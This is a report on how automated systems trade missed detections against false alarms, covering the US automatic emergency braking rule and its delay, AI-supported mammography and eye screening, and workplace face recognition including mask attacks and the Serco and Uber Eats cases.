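The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, proposed a compromise on the pedestrian tests. Cars would have to avoid the dummy entirely in tests at up to 30 km/h. In faster tests they could hit it, but at no more than 25 km/h. The Alliance said this would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10% and reduce false alarms. NHTSA rejected the proposal because it considered hitting a person unacceptable at any speed. This reasoning differs from the agency's own cost-benefit analysis, which gives each death a finite value and could in principle have compared the injuries with the false alarms avoided.

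The Alliance, Hyundai, Volkswagen and others also opposed the two false-alarm tests, even though they were worried about needless braking. They argued that the tests would add work without predicting how cars behave on real roads. A group of suppliers added that a carmaker could program a car to pass any specific test. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of safety groups and insurers, supported the tests, as did Consumer Reports. NHTSA kept the tests, reasoning that it can't test every situation but can stop known faults from returning. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't answer the carmakers' objection about real roads.

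### The proposed delay to 2031

The standard was due to apply from September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. In November 2024, NHTSA made minor corrections and rejected other requests for changes (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). The carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation then asked a federal appeals court to review the rule (*Petition for Review*, 2025). By April 2026, the lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect and in what form (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

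On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 and the one for small manufacturers to September 2032. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models still did not consistently avoid contact at high speeds and in poor light. The agency also asked for comments and data on needless braking and its dangers. The public has 60 days to respond after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 deadline applies until NHTSA makes a final decision.

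Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, objected the same day. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) called the delay unnecessary and urged NHTSA not to weaken the standard. She pointed out that the 2024 rule had given the industry more than five years to comply, that almost three of those years remained, and that 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking.

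Nearly all new vehicles already have automatic braking, so the dispute is mostly about how well it must work. On 2 December 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) article *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* announced that 20 carmakers had completed a voluntary pledge to fit automatic braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. But IIHS had earlier told NHTSA that only 33 of the 194 systems it rated for 2023 models avoided the pedestrian dummy in every daytime test, and only 12 of 114 did so in every night-time test.

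NHTSA estimated in 2024 that the standard would save 362 lives a year. At that rate, a two-year delay could lead to about 720 more deaths, a loss of $8.4 billion at the official value of a life. The toll would be lower if many cars met the standard early, as the agency expected, or if the technology would have saved fewer lives than it estimated. Carmakers could justify the delay by needless braking alone only if they showed that systems rushed out by 2029 would cause more harm through false alarms than they would prevent by stopping in time.

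## Clinical screening: missed disease, needless recalls and the second reader

Screening usually leaves time to check an uncertain result, unlike emergency braking, and a false alarm leads to another examination rather than a collision. A missed disease can still lead to death or loss of sight, and the harm depends on whether anyone else looks at the image. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, software sorted the X-rays but radiologists still read every one, whereas in an American system for diabetic eye disease, software alone determines who should see a specialist.

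### The Swedish breast-screening trial

European programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reading. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

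The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. At scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score throughout but were told to reveal the marks only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall every woman in the top 1% by risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

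Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the last results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result, either before the next screening or within two years.

| Result | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
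| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false positives and 44% fewer readings. Since sensitivity rose and specificity stayed the same, an operator would prefer the AI-supported design under almost any weighting of missed cancers against needless recalls.

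The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did so.

There is also a gap between the 76 extra cancers found and the drop of 11 in interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused any trouble. Finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble is called overdiagnosis, and it harms the patient, although it appears in the table as a success.

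An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), thought the extra cancers pointed to a real benefit, because most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues also found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules. This makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely, but only later screening rounds can show whether the AI-supported group then has correspondingly fewer cancers.

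The radiologists were also experienced, and all the mammograms came from one make of machine. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, but those women were still screened through standard care.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and treatment works best if it starts early. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect it without a doctor reading the images. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) reported that the software then gives one of two results: see an eye specialist, or come back in 12 months.

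Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics, in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic*. They compared its results with those of an expert reading centre that used better photographs. In the 819 people they could analyse, the results were:

| Measure | Required | Observed, adjusted | Observed, raw counts |
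|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 87.2% | 173 of 198 |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 556 of 621 |

The adjustment allows for the researchers' decision to recruit extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The requirement was looser than it appears in the table, because the statistical test had to rule out only a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%.

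Most of the 25 misses were among the less severe cases. The system caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight, including all 16 with the most advanced form. It did slightly worse when the researchers used a scan that measures the thickness of the retina, missing three of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

### What the second reader is worth

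With IDx-DR, a specialist examines only the patients the software flags, and so can correct a false alarm at the next appointment, but no one checks the patients it clears. According to the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a false positive may lead to unnecessary procedures and a false negative to delayed evaluation or treatment. The delay is a year if the patient returns on time. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, so the delay may often be longer.

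Suppose a missed case does H units of harm if nobody else catches it, where a false alarm costs 1 unit, and another reader has a chance s of catching it. The expected cost of a miss by the software is then

H × (1 − s).

If H is 50 and the other reader catches 70% of the cases the software misses, the expected harm of a software miss is 15 and the break-even probability is 1/16, or about 6%. Without the other reader, the expected harm is 50 and the break-even probability is 1/51, or about 2%. The threshold for flagging a patient should therefore be about a third as high for an autonomous system as for one used alongside a doctor who reads every image.

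Waiting for a doctor would not necessarily be better for patients. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists, examining patients directly, caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. If half of patients attended an examination that caught 73% of cases, doctors would find 36.5% of the disease. A system that caught 87% would find as much if 42% of patients used it, and many patients already visit the clinic for their diabetes.

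The clinic can also treat an unreadable photograph as a warning sign. The system couldn't get good enough images from 33 patients in the trial, and ten of them, almost a third, had the disease. According to the FDA's summary, clinics should retest such patients immediately or refer them to a specialist, which is sensible given that proportion.

Misses are also harder to learn from when nobody else reads the images. The Swedish researchers could trace missed cancers over two years of follow-up. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) points out that removing the clinician from the process gives up any continual feedback. The maker still has a financial reason to care about errors, because it assumes contractual liability in place of the clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls this arrangement exceptional.

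### Reading a cost ratio from a threshold

Medical researchers often compare tests with decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It starts with a threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a patient or doctor would want the next step, such as a biopsy. It doesn't require anyone to put a number on the harm of a missed cancer.

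Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give an example in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A doctor is willing to do at most ten prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, so the threshold is 10%. Nine needless biopsies are then an acceptable price for one cancer, which means that missing the cancer is nine times as bad as doing a needless biopsy. In general, a threshold t implies a cost ratio of

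R = (1 − t)/t.

This is the break-even rule solved for R. A threshold of 5% implies a ratio of 19, and a threshold of 2% implies a ratio of 49.

The next step is to calculate the net benefit of a test, which is the share of people correctly flagged minus a penalty for those wrongly flagged:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t).

Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. The last factor equals 1/R, so when R is 9, each false positive offsets one ninth of a detected case.

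The IDx-DR trial makes a good example. The system correctly flagged 173 of the 819 people and wrongly flagged 65. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is

173/819 − 65/819 × 1/9 = 0.202.

Using the system is therefore as good as finding 20.2 cases per 100 people without a single needless referral. Sending everyone to a specialist would find all 198 cases, if the specialists made no mistakes, but it would also mean 621 needless referrals. The table compares the two policies per 100 people:

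| Threshold | Cost ratio R | Use the system | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 20.2 | 15.8 |
| 5% | 19 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| 2% | 49 | 21.0 | 22.6 |

Referring everyone finds 25 more cases but makes 556 more needless referrals, or about 22 per extra case. It is the better policy only if a missed case is more than about 22 times as bad as a needless referral. This threshold depends on the prevalence, which was high in this trial. If 10% of patients had the disease, the threshold would be about 64, using the adjusted error rates.

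A decision curve plots the net benefit of a test over a range of thresholds, because people reasonably differ in how they weigh missed disease against needless follow-up. Vickers and colleagues mention a patient with school-age children who wants to find any lethal cancer early, and an older patient whose doctor doubts that early detection would help. An operator can adopt a test with some confidence if it has the highest net benefit over the whole reasonable range. For breast-cell samples, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) used thresholds of 5% to 30%. A 5% threshold treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 30% threshold treats it as about 2.3 times as bad.

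The method detects faults that other measures miss. Vickers and colleagues imagine a model whose predictions are all ten times too low. It would still rank patients correctly and have the same AUC, but it would predict a 4% risk of cancer for a man whose risk was 40%, and he would turn down a biopsy he needed.

### How many false alarms people accept

Surveys can suggest how much weight to give missed disease relative to needless recalls. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* (Pillay, Guitard and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 82 studies for a Canadian guideline. In a US survey of 479 people, 80% said they would accept 100 false positives for each life saved, 63% would accept 500, and 37% would accept 10,000 or more.

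People accept far fewer false positives if each one leads to a biopsy. When 810 people in France chose between hypothetical screening programmes, 92% accepted ten needless biopsies per death prevented, but only 48% accepted 30. The number people accept may also depend on the disease. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (2025), participants accepted an average of 205 extra false positives per life saved.

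These ratios are for a life saved, but setting a screening threshold requires a ratio for a missed cancer. If one in ten cancers found at screening means a life saved, someone who accepts 500 false positives per life would accept 50 per cancer. The AI-supported group in Sweden had only 2.3 false positives per cancer found, so by this standard the radiologists could have recalled more women. But 2.3 is an average, and further recalls would produce more false positives per cancer, because women just below the threshold are less likely to have cancer. At a ratio of 50, lowering the threshold would be worthwhile as long as it found at least one more cancer for every 50 extra false positives.

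Measurements of quality of life give a rough check on the surveys. Pillay and colleagues estimate, with low certainty, that a false positive lowers quality of life by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). If the effect lasted a year, and saving a life added 20 healthy years, saving one life would offset the harm of about 570 false positives. If the effect lasted three months, the figure would be about 2,300. Both figures are within the range of the survey answers, though the 20 years and the two durations are assumptions.

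### What a false positive does to a patient

Researchers disagree about how long the distress lasts. *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram* (Gram, Lund and Slenker, 1990) reports interviews with 126 Norwegian women 18 months after a false positive. Of these women, 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women whose result had been negative. Seven called the false positive the worst thing they had ever experienced, but most remembered it as one of many minor sources of stress. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* (2019) describes two European studies in which the effects of a false positive were still worse than those of a negative result three years later, and an American study in which the anxiety had gone within a year.

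Part of the distress may come from waiting. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* (2015) cites research in which doctors had cleared only 64% of women with false positives after six months, and about 90% after a year. A European woman who attends screening every two years from age 50 to 69 has about a 20% chance of at least one false positive, and a 3% chance of a needless biopsy.

A false positive can also lead to a missed cancer, if it puts a woman off screening. In Gram and colleagues' study, 98% of the women with false positives said they would attend again, but actual attendance may differ. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 3.5 million American screenings in which 77% of women returned after a correct negative, but only 61% after a false positive that required an early follow-up. In other data, attendance fell by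 only about 3%, but the women who stayed away had roughly three times the odds of an interval cancer. A full estimate of the harm from a false positive should include some of that risk.

### Who would alter a scan

All the errors described so far are accidental. An attack requires someone who gains from a wrong reading, and patients normally want an accurate one.

The best-known motive for altering scans is billing fraud, which Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues described in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019). If an insurer pays for a procedure only when software confirms the diagnosis, a clinic could alter a healthy patient's scan until the software reports disease. An insurer that wanted to avoid paying would have a motive to hide disease. Someone who wanted to hurt a patient or discredit a hospital might also hide disease, but would first need access to the images.

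Billing fraud of this kind creates false positives rather than hiding disease. The false positives waste money and may lead to treatment that the patient doesn't need. A doctor's check offers little protection if the doctor is the one committing the fraud, so the insurer would need a reader of its own.

Finlayson and colleagues described what could happen. There appears to be no confirmed public case of an adversarial example fooling a clinical screening system, although a successful attack might go unnoticed. For now, ordinary misses are the larger known problem. An attacker would have had to hide about a quarter of the 338 cancers found at screening to cause as many misses as the 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group.

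There is also little evidence on how well the systems in use would resist an attack. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that IDx-DR is more robust to small changes in an image because it has separate, overlapping detectors for different signs of disease, but their trial tested it only on genuine photographs of patients. The FDA's summary includes data integrity and malware among its cybersecurity considerations. Such controls can protect a photograph on its way to the server, but they may not stop a clinic from altering it before sending it.

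### Whether a doctor would catch the error

Alkhowaiter and colleagues' healthcare weights rely on a doctor catching most errors. Experiments on wrong AI advice test this assumption well, because a successful attack would present a doctor with wrong advice.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran one such experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers chose the right category 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and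 very experienced readers 45.5%.

If the same figures applied to attacks, 54.5% to 80.2% of them would get past the doctor, not the 20% expected by an operator who assumed the doctor would catch 80%. A missed attack would then do about three to four times as much harm as the operator had assumed. This probably overstates the problem, because correct advice may have helped the radiologists reach 80%, and choosing the wrong category doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

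Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, once without AI findings and once with them, some of which were false. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of the scans with false findings unremarkable when working alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the AI's marks. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it didn't change. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. The experiment tested false findings of disease, the kind of error billing fraud would produce, but didn't test hidden disease.

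*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025) measured how people who interpret X-rays changed their answers after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. Participants answered before seeing the feedback, which may be why their accuracy fell less than that of the radiologists in the mammography experiment, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

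On those averages, the feedback does more good than harm unless it is wrong more than about 74% of the time. Because the software is right about most mammograms, AI support can improve screening overall, as it did in Sweden. It can still make an attack more dangerous, because an attacker can make the software wrong about the mammograms they choose.

An attack on a system like the Swedish one could weaken several safeguards at once. Suppose someone alters a mammogram that shows a cancer so that the AI scores it 3 instead of 10. One radiologist then reads it instead of two, and that radiologist sees a low score and no marks around the tumour. Even two radiologists working without AI found only 73.8% of cancers in the trial, so one who has seen a reassuring score may well miss the cancer.

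Hiding the score until the radiologist has recorded an opinion should help. An operator could also send images flagged by an attack detector to a second radiologist who doesn't see the score. The extra work would be manageable even with a poor detector. The better sparse-autoencoder detector had a false-alarm rate of 13% on medical images. At that rate, the extra checks would add about 6,900 readings for the 53,043 women in the AI-supported group, or 14% of the 48,444 readings that the software saved. Each false alarm would add one reading, and the woman need not be told unless the second radiologist also sees something suspicious.

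## Workplace face recognition: attendance clocks, doors and work accounts

A false alarm in screening leads to another examination. When a camera at work fails to recognise an employee, they may lose pay, wait outside a locked door, or lose access to the app that supplies their work, depending on what the camera controls. Employees also have more reason to cheat than patients do. Few patients want a wrong reading of their scan, but an employee who is running late may want the attendance clock to accept a colleague's face as theirs.

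### One-to-one checks and one-to-many searches

Face recognition software converts each photograph of a face into a list of numbers called a template. It scores how similar two templates are and accepts them as the same person if the score is above a threshold. Patrick Grother, who works on the face recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the threshold in *Face Recognition* (2026) as something the system's owner sets to carry out a policy.

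In a one-to-one check, the employee claims an identity, for example with a badge or login, and the system compares their face with that person's stored photo. In a one-to-many search, the employee just looks at the camera and the system compares their face with every stored photo.

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that it rejects. A search gives a stranger many chances of a false match. If the false match rate is f and there are N people on file, the chance that a stranger matches at least one of them is

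1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 employees on file, a stranger has about a 1% chance of matching one of them. A stranger with a stolen badge, who must match its owner's photo, has only a 0.001% chance. A secure door should therefore require a badge as well as a face. The 1% figure assumes that the comparisons are independent, and Grother notes that with some search algorithms the chance hardly grows as more people are added.

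### A year of clocking in

NIST tests algorithms that developers send in. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarises the results as of 19 October 2026. Neurotechnology sells face recognition software and calculated the medians itself.

The test most like an attendance clock uses photos from unattended kiosks. Many of these show the face at an angle, and some cut off part of it or include other people in the background. An easier test compares visa photos with webcam pictures taken by staff at border crossings.

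The table applies both sets of results to a firm of 1,000 employees who each clock in and out on 230 days a year, which makes 460,000 checks. The calculation assumes that everyone is honest and makes only one attempt per check, and that the firm's camera and software perform as well as those in the test.

| Photos | Algorithm | False non-match rate | False rejections a year | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
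| Unattended kiosk | Best | 3.34% | 15,400 | 15 |
| Unattended kiosk | Median | 13.17% | 60,600 | 61 |
| Taken by border staff | Best | 0.14% | 640 | 0.6 |
| Taken by border staff | Median | 0.78% | 3,600 | 3.6 |

The kiosk figures are for a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and the other figures are for a stricter rate of 1 in a million. A firm might do better than the kiosk figures because its employees use the same camera every day and learn where to stand.

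Employees can also try again. A second try would cut the 15,400 false rejections to about 510 if failures were independent, but the cause of a failure often persists. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of lighting that under-exposes dark skin or over-exposes fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height for someone very tall or short.

Suppose 67 of the 1,000 employees fail half the time and everyone else always passes. The average failure rate is still about 3.3%, but even with a second try there are now 7,700 false rejections a year, or 115 for each of the 67. An employer should therefore count rejections per person, because the average doesn't show that a few people fail every week. A new stored photo or a better lamp might solve the problem.

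False matches are much rarer. If 1 check in 1,000 came from an employee using their own face to try to clock in as a colleague, there would be 460 attempts a year. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, one would succeed about every 200 years.

If a clock searches all the stored photos and fails to recognise an employee, it may match them to a colleague and credit the colleague with the hours. At the best kiosk rate, this would happen about 150 times a year if the two errors are independent. The number would probably be lower in a workforce of both men and women, because the tests compared people only with others of the same sex.

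### Differences between groups

False match rates vary widely between groups. Grother gives figures for an algorithm from March 2023, with its threshold set for an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 for two Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for two Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for two Nigerian women over 65.

These differences matter most in searches. If a firm has 20 young Kenyan women on file, a stranger from the same group has about a 9.5% chance of matching one of them. Other algorithms may do better or worse, so an employer needs the figures for the one it plans to buy.

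False non-match rates vary less. In *NIST Symposium*, a set of slides from about 2024, Grother, Ngan and Watson report rates from 0.16% to 0.54% for a competitive American algorithm, depending on the person's country of birth. They list time and attendance among the uses where these errors occur, because nearly everyone at the clock is who they claim to be.

False non-matches and false matches have different remedies. Grother and colleagues blame differences in false non-matches mainly on poor photography, which an employer can improve. Differences in false matches, which they blame on the algorithm, occur even with excellent photos. An employer can buy a different algorithm or raise the threshold until the false match rate is acceptable for the worst-affected group, but a higher threshold will cause more false rejections for everybody.

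### Photos, masks and screens

Someone who doesn't look like a colleague can still try to pass as them with a presentation attack, which means showing the camera a fake such as a printed photo, a mask or a face on a phone screen. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model works, as someone calculating pixel changes would, and can often find a photo of the colleague on social media. A supervisor standing next to the clock would notice a paper mask at once, but an unattended clock needs an automatic detector for these attacks.

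The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for these detectors. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector classifies as genuine faces. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine faces that it classifies as attacks. Testers calculate APCER separately for each kind of attack, since a detector that catches most photos may still miss many masks.

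An impostor must get past the detector and match the victim's photo. If the detector misses 30% of masks and the face matcher accepts 80% of the missed ones, 24% of the attacks succeed.

In 2023, NIST published a test of 82 detectors from 45 developers on nine kinds of attack. According to Grother and colleagues, the detectors worked well against printed photos, screens and flexible silicone masks, but none worked well against all nine kinds. NIST did not disclose which kinds were hardest to detect. Accuracy improved when the testers combined several detectors or used video instead of a single image.

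These tests covered only what a person holds up to a camera. A gig worker who takes a selfie on their own phone might be able to feed the app a prepared video in place of the camera's picture, which is harder to do with a clock the employer has fixed to a wall.

### How often employees cheat

Alkhowaiter and colleagues assumed that employees would rarely try to exploit an attendance system's errors, but there are reports of people doing so. NDTV's *The $2 Hack Used By Chinese Workers To Outsmart Facial Recognition* describes a neighbourhood office in Wenzhou, China, where staff made masks from printed pictures of absent colleagues' faces and used them to clock those colleagues in. A resident reported them to the authorities in 2025.

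The low price is important. Fortune (2019) reported an earlier test in which the company Kneron used masks to fool the Chinese payment systems AliPay and WeChat. Kneron thought such fraud was unlikely to be widespread because of where it had got its masks, but the staff in Wenzhou needed only a printer.

Clocking in for a colleague, or "buddy punching", is older than face recognition. NoahFace's *Fraud Detection and Prevention* mentions a worker who carried the access cards of at least ten friends to a site to clock them all in early. NoahFace sells face recognition clocks, so it has an interest in such stories. ASIS International's *Eyes on the Clock* points out that the motive isn't always fraud, as when somebody clocks in for a co-worker who is running late.

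None of this shows how common cheating is. Vendors often repeat that buddy punching costs 1.5% to 5% of payroll. Neeyamo's *How facial recognition is simplifying time and attendance management* attributes the figure to "APA", but there seems to be no published study behind it. The upper figure is also hard to believe for a whole workforce, because the average employee would have to gain 24 minutes of unearned pay in every eight-hour day.

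A few cheats can still produce a high attack rate, because they clock in and out every day. If five of the 1,000 employees always had a colleague clock in and out for them using a mask, 1 scan in 200 would be an attack. If one employee did this one day a week, about 1 scan in 5,000 would be.

Suppose the clock's detector misses 10% of attacks and flags 1% of genuine faces. With five regular cheats, it would raise about 4,600 false alarms a year and catch about 2,070 attacks, so 31% of its flags would be correct. With the single weekly cheat, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Most employees are probably honest, but an employer can't tell from that which of these situations it is in.

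### One matcher, three break-even points

An employer could use the same software at an attendance clock and at the door to a dangerous area, and a delivery platform could use it to check who is using a courier's account. The consequences below are invented. At the clock, accepting an impostor costs the employer an hour's unearned pay, and a false rejection costs the employee a day's pay if nobody corrects it. At the door, a false acceptance lets in an untrained person who may get hurt or hurt others, and a wrongly rejected employee waits for most of an hour. On the platform, a false acceptance lets an unknown person make deliveries for a day, and a wrongly rejected courier loses about two months' income.

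| Where | Accepting an impostor | False rejection without a fallback | Break-even without a fallback | Cost of the fallback | Break-even with the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance clock | £13 | £104 | 89% | £0.05 | 0.4% |
| Door | £10,000 | £10 | 0.1% | £1 | 0.01% |
| Work account | £200 | £5,000 | 96% | £5 | 2.5% |

The break-even column gives the probability that the person is an impostor above which it is cheaper to reject them, or use the fallback, than to accept them. The fallbacks are a supervisor's ten-second look at the clock's photo, a guard's two-minute check at the door, and a ten-minute video call with the courier. The table assumes that the fallback is always right.

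Without a fallback, the clock should accept someone who is probably an impostor, but the door should stay shut even for someone who is almost certainly an employee. The 2023 study used a single break-even probability for face recognition, 73%, which would be reasonable for a clock with no fallback but dangerously high for the door. Adding a fallback lowers the break-even probability by a factor of about 230 at the clock, 40 for the account and 10 at the door. The reduction is greatest where the fallback replaces a large loss with a few seconds of somebody's time.

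### The order against Serco Leisure

The table leaves out one harm to employees that occurs even when the software makes no mistakes. Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres in the UK, began using face and fingerprint scans to record attendance in May 2017, according to the law firm DLA Piper. On 23 February 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, ordered Serco Leisure, Serco Jersey and seven associated trusts to stop. The ICO's *Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts* (2024) states that they had unlawfully processed the data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. According to the law firm Michalsons, they had three months to comply and also had to destroy any biometric data they didn't need to keep.

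The ICO found that Serco had not shown the scans to be necessary or proportionate, since ID cards or fobs would be less intrusive, and that it had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid and offered no alternative (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICO Bans Serco Leisure's Use of Facial Recognition for Employee Attendance*). The regulator thought employees were unlikely to feel able to refuse, given Serco's power over them.

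According to National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*, Serco replied that it had introduced the technology to make clocking in "easier and simpler". The company also said that staff had received it well and that its outside lawyers had said it was permitted.

None of the ICO's reasons depends on how often the scanners made mistakes, so a more accurate system would have faced the same objections. An employer should therefore compare face recognition with a fob before choosing a threshold. An employer that already issues fobs as a fallback has to explain why it also needs the camera. If the reason is that employees lend each other their fobs, it needs evidence that this happens often enough in its own workplace to justify scanning everybody's face.

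### The Uber Eats courier

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. To get work, he had to take selfies, which Microsoft software compared with his profile picture. Uber used the check for safety and to meet its UK licensing requirements, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*. In 2021, Uber Eats removed him from the platform. Bates Wells, the law firm that represented him, reports that the company cited "continued mismatches" in his photos.

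Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation in October 2021. Uber Eats asked the employment tribunal to throw it out, but a judge refused in 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023 (Moss, 2024, *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*). The two sides settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, while the case was still at a preliminary stage, so no tribunal decided whether the software discriminated against him. Uber Eats had reinstated him, and he was still working for it when the case ended.

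Uber said that its system included "robust human review", but Manjang claimed that no human had reviewed his checks, according to Biometric Update. The site also reported that his union was still collecting cases of couriers dismissed after false non-matches.

How strongly repeated mismatches suggest an impostor depends on why honest people fail. Suppose someone other than the account holder is using 1 in 100 courier accounts, and the platform suspends any courier who fails three checks in a row. If honest couriers fail at random 3.34% of the time, only about 1 in 270 suspended couriers will be honest. Now suppose that 1 in 100 honest couriers has a poor profile picture and fails half the time. About 1 in 9 suspended couriers will then be honest, although the average failure rate has hardly changed.

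A human reviewer may not solve this. Grother considers algorithms far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or short of time. A reviewer who sees the same dark selfie and poor profile picture could easily repeat the software's mistake. A new profile picture, or a video call in which the courier shows an identity document, would provide new evidence. If the courier can keep working until then, they lose a few minutes to a false rejection instead of losing their job.

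### Whose stakes are low

An attendance check that wrongly credits an hour's pay makes little difference to a firm with 1,000 employees, but an employee who wrongly loses a day's pay loses more than 0.4% of their income for the year. A courier whose account is wrongly closed has even more at stake. *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, published by Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), describes how face recognition checks left the courier, Manjang, unable to get work through the app. The EHRC helped to fund his case.

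The employer or platform chooses the threshold, but a false rejection mostly harms the worker. An employer may save money when the clock wrongly rejects somebody and nobody corrects the timesheet, and a platform can usually give the delivery to another courier. An operator that counted only its own losses would therefore set the threshold too high. One remedy is to make operators compensate workers for these errors, for example by paying couriers for the time they were wrongly suspended.

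Attendance products already offer gentler and harsher responses to a mismatch. Timetastic flags the photo for a manager to approve or reject later. Roubler can send an alert or block the timesheet, and an authorised manager can override the block. The alert is better for honest employees, because their hours count unless a manager finds a problem. At ten seconds per photo, reviewing the 15,400 false rejections in the earlier example would take about 43 hours a year, or 168 hours with the median algorithm. A supervisor who knows the staff should be much better at checking the photos than a stranger, since people are good at recognising familiar faces.

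Roubler's default setting accepts a "90% match", and the company suggests a lower number for employers with poor cameras. But Grother and colleagues stress that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the photo shows the right person. An employer that lowers the number will reject fewer honest employees and accept more impostors, without knowing how many more. Improving the lighting would reduce false rejections without accepting more impostors.

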